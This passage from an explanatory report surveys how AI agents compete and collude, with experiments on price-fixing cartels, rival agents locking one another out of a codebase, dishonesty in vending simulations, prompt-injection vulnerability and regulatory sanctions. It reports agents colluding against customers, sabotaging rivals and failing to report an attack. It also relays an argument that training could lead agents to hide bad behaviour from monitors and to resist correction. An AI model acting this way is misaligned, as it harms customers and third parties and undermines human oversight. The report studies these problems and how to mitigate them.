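
An agent can avoid this charge by opening a second account, which comes with its own free request. The charge also has no effect on an agent that ignores its principal's spending, for example because its only goal is to get a job through.

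A charge can also reflect the harm to others. In the earlier example of four assistants sharing an API, heavy use by one assistant reduces the payoff of each of the other three by 0.5 units. Any charge above 0.5 units makes restraint worthwhile, but a charge of 1.5 units, the full harm to the others, would still let an assistant with an urgent job worth 3 units pay for heavy use. A strict quota would prevent that, but it is easier to set because the provider does not have to estimate the harm.

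Lee and colleagues suggest priority queues and caps on each agent's allocation for platforms where the agents of well-resourced users take most of the appointments or other scarce goods. They tested neither rule. A priority queue serves urgent requests first, which gives agents a reason to call every request urgent. Lee and colleagues warn that turn-taking may work for a few agents but break down among many, if some flood the communication channels to get ahead.

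Clear ownership can settle which agent yields, as in the "bourgeois" strategy, where the non-owner gives way. If ownership goes to whoever claims a resource first, agents may race to claim it. Assigning ownership by lottery avoids this race. Under either rule, an agent still can't do its only task if another agent owns the resource it needs.

### What Anthropic changed in training

Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors in Andon Labs' vending simulations. In the model's system card, Anthropic attributes the improvement to dropping the part of Opus 4.7's training that covered business skills and resistance to adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this training had inadvertently contributed to dishonesty and other misconduct. Andon Labs found no clear cases of the earlier misconduct when it tested Opus 4.8 in Vending-Bench 2, the version without competing agents.

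Opus 4.8 also made much less money. The table shows the models' final balances at two reasoning effort settings.

| Model | High effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | $7,971 | $10,937 |
| Opus 4.8 | $5,787 | $2,992 |

Anthropic attributes the losses to scammers and weaker negotiation. Andon Labs reports that in one run Opus 4.8 sent more than $9,000 to a seller of an overpriced "membership". Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. But Opus 4.8 also often left its machine mostly empty, which has little to do with being too trusting. The gap between the models was also much smaller at high effort than at maximum effort. The missing training may therefore explain only part of the difference.

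Anthropic's explanation for the improved behaviour is plausible, but Anthropic does not report comparing two models that differ only in this training. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices in the competitive Arena, though less often, so Anderson's claim that the bad behaviours "disappeared" when Anthropic removed the training is an overstatement. Anthropic's explanation also doesn't cover Opus 4.6, which organised a cartel, or Claude Fable 5, which Andon Labs considers a step back toward the earlier models. It doesn't explain why some Claude models reached more truces as coding agents either.

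Opus 4.8 was somewhat more vulnerable to prompt injection than Opus 4.7, although Anthropic's additional safeguards closed the gap in practice. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi thinks the likely cause was the removal of the training.

The next model in the series, Opus 5, resisted prompt injection much better and had the best results so far on Anthropic's automated alignment audit. But it colluded in all six of its Arena games in July. A good result on a general audit is therefore weak evidence of how a model will treat its competitors and customers.

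### Resisting exploitation without starting fights

An agent that guards against scams will sometimes suspect an honest partner. Suppose 5% of suppliers are dishonest, and an agent suspects 90% of those but also 20% of the honest ones. Then about four in five of the suppliers it suspects are honest. If it responds to suspicion with lies or threats, it mostly harms honest suppliers and gives them a reason to retaliate.

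Making the agent more suspicious of everyone would catch more scammers but also harm more honest suppliers. It can catch more scammers and harm fewer honest suppliers only by getting better at telling the two apart.

Anthropic tested this ability in two ways. In one experiment, a model chose routes and made similar decisions based on reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the model could notice contradictions, but nobody warned it that a scout might lie. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy on the route decisions, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

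The other experiment tested whether agents would trust a peer who was right. Groups of four chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and only one agent knew each decisive fact. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Mythos 5 groups did so in about 85% of episodes, and groups of other models in 17% to 36%.

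Mythos 5 did best in both experiments, so a model can become better at spotting liars without becoming too suspicious of honest peers. But this ability doesn't guarantee restraint. In the coding experiment, Mythos 5 agents sometimes locked out their rivals before agreeing to a truce.

Anderson points out another drawback of training agents to withstand exploitation. An agent that resists pressure from other agents may also hold on to its current goal more firmly when people try to correct it.

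### Why a channel can produce a truce or a cartel

In both a truce and a cartel, agents agree not to gain at each other's expense. A communication channel helps with both, because agents can propose terms, explain their intentions and threaten to retaliate.

Agreements between agents differ in who else they affect. Two coding agents that stop deleting each other's work need not harm anyone else. In the earlier example of price competition, two firms that raise their markups from $20 to $40 gain $800 per round between them, while their customers lose $2,000. An agent that considers only its own payoff and its rival's cannot distinguish these cases.

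Anthropic suggests that a central forum where agents could agree on protocols might help with the flooded job queue. It cautions that the result would depend on the agents' prompts and motivations and on how readily the model collaborates. But Anthropic's selling agents used their private channel to agree on minimum prices. Letting customers and regulators read such a channel would make explicit agreements easier to detect, although sellers can also coordinate by watching one another's prices.

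### Telling models how similar they are

Agents that cannot communicate may still cooperate if each expects the other to make the same choice. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) had nine models play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma after telling each how similar the other player was to it, from 0% to 100%.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If a player's opponent makes the same choice with probability X and otherwise defects, the player gets 3X on average by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so cooperating is better when X is above one-third. If the opponent instead makes the opposite choice whenever it doesn't match, the threshold is two-thirds.

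This reasoning is controversial because one player's choice does not cause the other's. Under evidential decision theory, a player's own choice is evidence about what a similar player will do. Under causal decision theory, this correlation is irrelevant, so a player should defect however similar the players are.

Without any mention of similarity, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the nine always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of trials at 80% similarity, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher scores. Each result comes from only ten trials.

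The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoffs and rarely about the total for both players. A similarity score could therefore help even selfish agents cooperate, but only if it predicts what the other agent will do.

Models were poor at judging whether the score was meaningful. Kundu and colleagues told them that it came from a particular test, such as moral dilemmas, personality questions or random coin tosses. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated at high scores even when the score was based on coin tosses or dice. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly treated these scores as meaningless, though they still cooperated in some trials when the score was 100%.

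The researchers then calculated real scores for pairs drawn from five of the models. In this game, each player got 1 point if both defected and 2 if both cooperated. Players averaged 1.73 points when the scores measured agreement on moral questions, but only 1.02 when they measured agreement on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult knowledge test on which the models' answers often differed.

In another version, the models judged how similar they were after reading each other's exam answers and reasoning. The average rose to 1.62, because they rated themselves as similar despite giving different answers. They were cooperating on weak evidence, and a dishonest player could exploit this by supplying a false score and then defecting.

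Similarity scores were also much less effective in games with more than two players, so they may help little when dozens of assistants share an API. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents could use such signals to collude against users or third parties.

### Public rules with fines

An outside body can also punish collusion. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested this in a market where two firms each decided how much of two products to make. Firms in such a market can collude by each taking over one product. The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, paired with themselves and with one another, and ran 90 games under each of three regimes:

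- **No rules.** The firms simply maximised profit.
- **A written ban.** The prompt prohibited collusion and market division, but nobody enforced it.
- **Monitoring and sanctions.** A program looked for signs of collusion and could issue warnings, fines and temporary suspensions under published rules.

A sanction deters a selfish firm from colluding only if its cost, multiplied by the chance of detection, is at least as large as the gain from colluding. In the earlier example of price competition, colluding raises a firm's profit from $1,200 to $1,600 per round. A fine of 35% of profit, the lowest rate in this experiment, would cost the firm $560, so it would deter collusion only if the chance of detection were at least 71%. With a fine of 100%, the highest rate, a 25% chance would be enough.

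The researchers rated collusion in each game from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe).

| | No rules | Written ban | Monitoring and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Games with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Sanctions reduced the average rating for all six pairings. The written ban had no reliable effect, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it.

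The threat of sanctions alone was rarely enough. The program took action in 81 of the 90 games and imposed 427 fines. In games with sanctions, the first took effect around the fifth round. Firms under this regime also received notices each round about their status and how to return to good standing. The experiment does not separate the effect of these notices from that of the fines, so some of the improvement may come from the notices.

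The results are also less informative about customers. The program penalised firms for specialising in one product and for dominating a product's market, and the researchers used the same two features to rate collusion. A firm could avoid both features by making some of each product while keeping total output low and prices high. Lower profits suggest more competition, but fines also reduced profits. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds.

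### Damages and a new competitor

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared three remedies in the market Fish and colleagues used. Two sellers using DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices for 300 rounds, with seven runs for each combination of remedy and prompt. The table shows the results for a prompt that told sellers not to undermine profitability. An index of 0 means the competitive price and 1 means the monopoly price.

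| Remedy | Price index | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning in the prompt that the market is under monitoring | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Damages deducted from profits | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| Third seller with random prices | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

The damages rule kept a running total of each seller's overcharges. Each round, it multiplied this total by a probability of detection, which rose with market prices, and deducted the result from the seller's profit. Sellers saw only the reduced profit, and Garra found no clear evidence that they realised a regulator was involved.

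Garra based this rule on a 2005 model by Harrington, in which a fixed fine does not change the price a cartel eventually charges, because the fine is the same whether the overcharge is large or small. Damages that grow with the overcharge give the cartel a reason to charge less.

A real regulator would find the damages rule harder to apply because it would have to estimate the competitive price, which Garra could calculate from the simulation's demand formula. The sample is also small, and if damages had no effect, a difference as large as seven runs against three would still occur about 7% of the time.

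The third seller had the largest effect, even though it chose prices at random around the old competitive level. This is partly ordinary competition, since a third seller also lowers the competitive price from 1.47 to 1.38. But someone would have to run the third business, and Garra notes that prices below the competitive level are not necessarily a good target.

The sellers' instructions had a larger effect than the damages rule. Another prompt encouraged aggressive experiments and reminded sellers that undercutting usually increases sales. With no regulation, this prompt produced an index of −0.17 instead of 0.57. However, a firm that profits from high prices has little reason to choose it.

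### Asking a human to decide

Fines can discourage sabotage, but they cannot resolve incompatible instructions. If two principals tell their agents to write a company's backend in different programming languages, someone with authority over both principals has to choose the language.

An agent that pauses to ask for a decision can lose to a rival that keeps working, like a lone cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The system can prevent this by freezing the disputed resource for both agents as soon as one asks. But an agent that is losing could then ask just to delay its rival, so the freeze needs a time limit or a penalty for misuse.

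People are also too slow to judge every dispute. They could decide who owns a server or how to divide its capacity, but they couldn't rule on each request when 30 arrive every second. Anthropic notes that today's institutions assume oversight at human speed will be enough.

Agents may not ask at all. Anderson knows of no evidence that any of the OpenAI agents involved in the attack on Hugging Face tried to report or stop it. He suggests that agents that found the others' message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

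When agents form a price cartel, their principals are poor judges of the agents' conduct because they benefit from the high prices. Protecting customers therefore requires a platform, court or competition authority that can act against the principals' wishes.

### What competition law covers

American and European law both distinguish between agreeing on prices and independently responding to a competitor. Section 1 of the American Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits anticompetitive agreements and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly coordinate without a formal agreement.

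A price-fixing agreement is still illegal when an algorithm carries it out. But independently matching a competitor's price does not by itself violate either rule. Companies whose simple learning programs reach high prices without communicating would therefore be difficult to prosecute under these provisions, even if customers pay as much as they would under a cartel.

Messages between agents about minimum prices look much more like an agreement than parallel pricing does. It is less clear how courts would treat a firm whose agent made such an agreement without any employee knowing. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite legal research on how algorithms make it harder to distinguish parallel pricing from agreement.

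### When preventing conflict encourages collusion

Anderson argues that training against one kind of failure can make another more likely. Agents trained to work together may fight less but collude more readily, and they may develop ways to communicate that are harder to monitor. Agents trained to compete may exploit or attack one another. If developers reward each agent for its share of a group's success, agents have reasons to exaggerate their contributions and hide their work from others.

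Anderson believes that adding a model to penalise bad behaviour during training would not solve this, because as long as the behaviour helps agents earn rewards, training also encourages them to hide it from that model.

Among Claude models, Mythos 5 nearly always reached a truce as a coding agent, while Fable 5, released alongside it, organised cartels, which fits Anderson's concern. But Opus 4.6 also organised a cartel, and most of its coding episodes did not end in a truce, so a model that is good at forming cartels can still be poor at reaching truces.

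One possible reply to Anderson is that rules can prohibit only cooperation that harms outsiders. The sanctions in the Cournot experiment applied to firms that divided a market, so they would not stop coding agents from agreeing to a truce. Such rules work only if a regulator can recognise the harm. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite research that treats the boundary between harmful collusion and beneficial cooperation as an open problem.

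Researchers could test Anderson's argument more directly by training two versions of a model, one with extra practice at cooperating, and placing both in a shared codebase and in a market. If the extra training led to more truces and more cartels, there would be a real tension between reducing conflict and preventing collusion. If it led only to more truces, developers could reduce conflict without making collusion worse.
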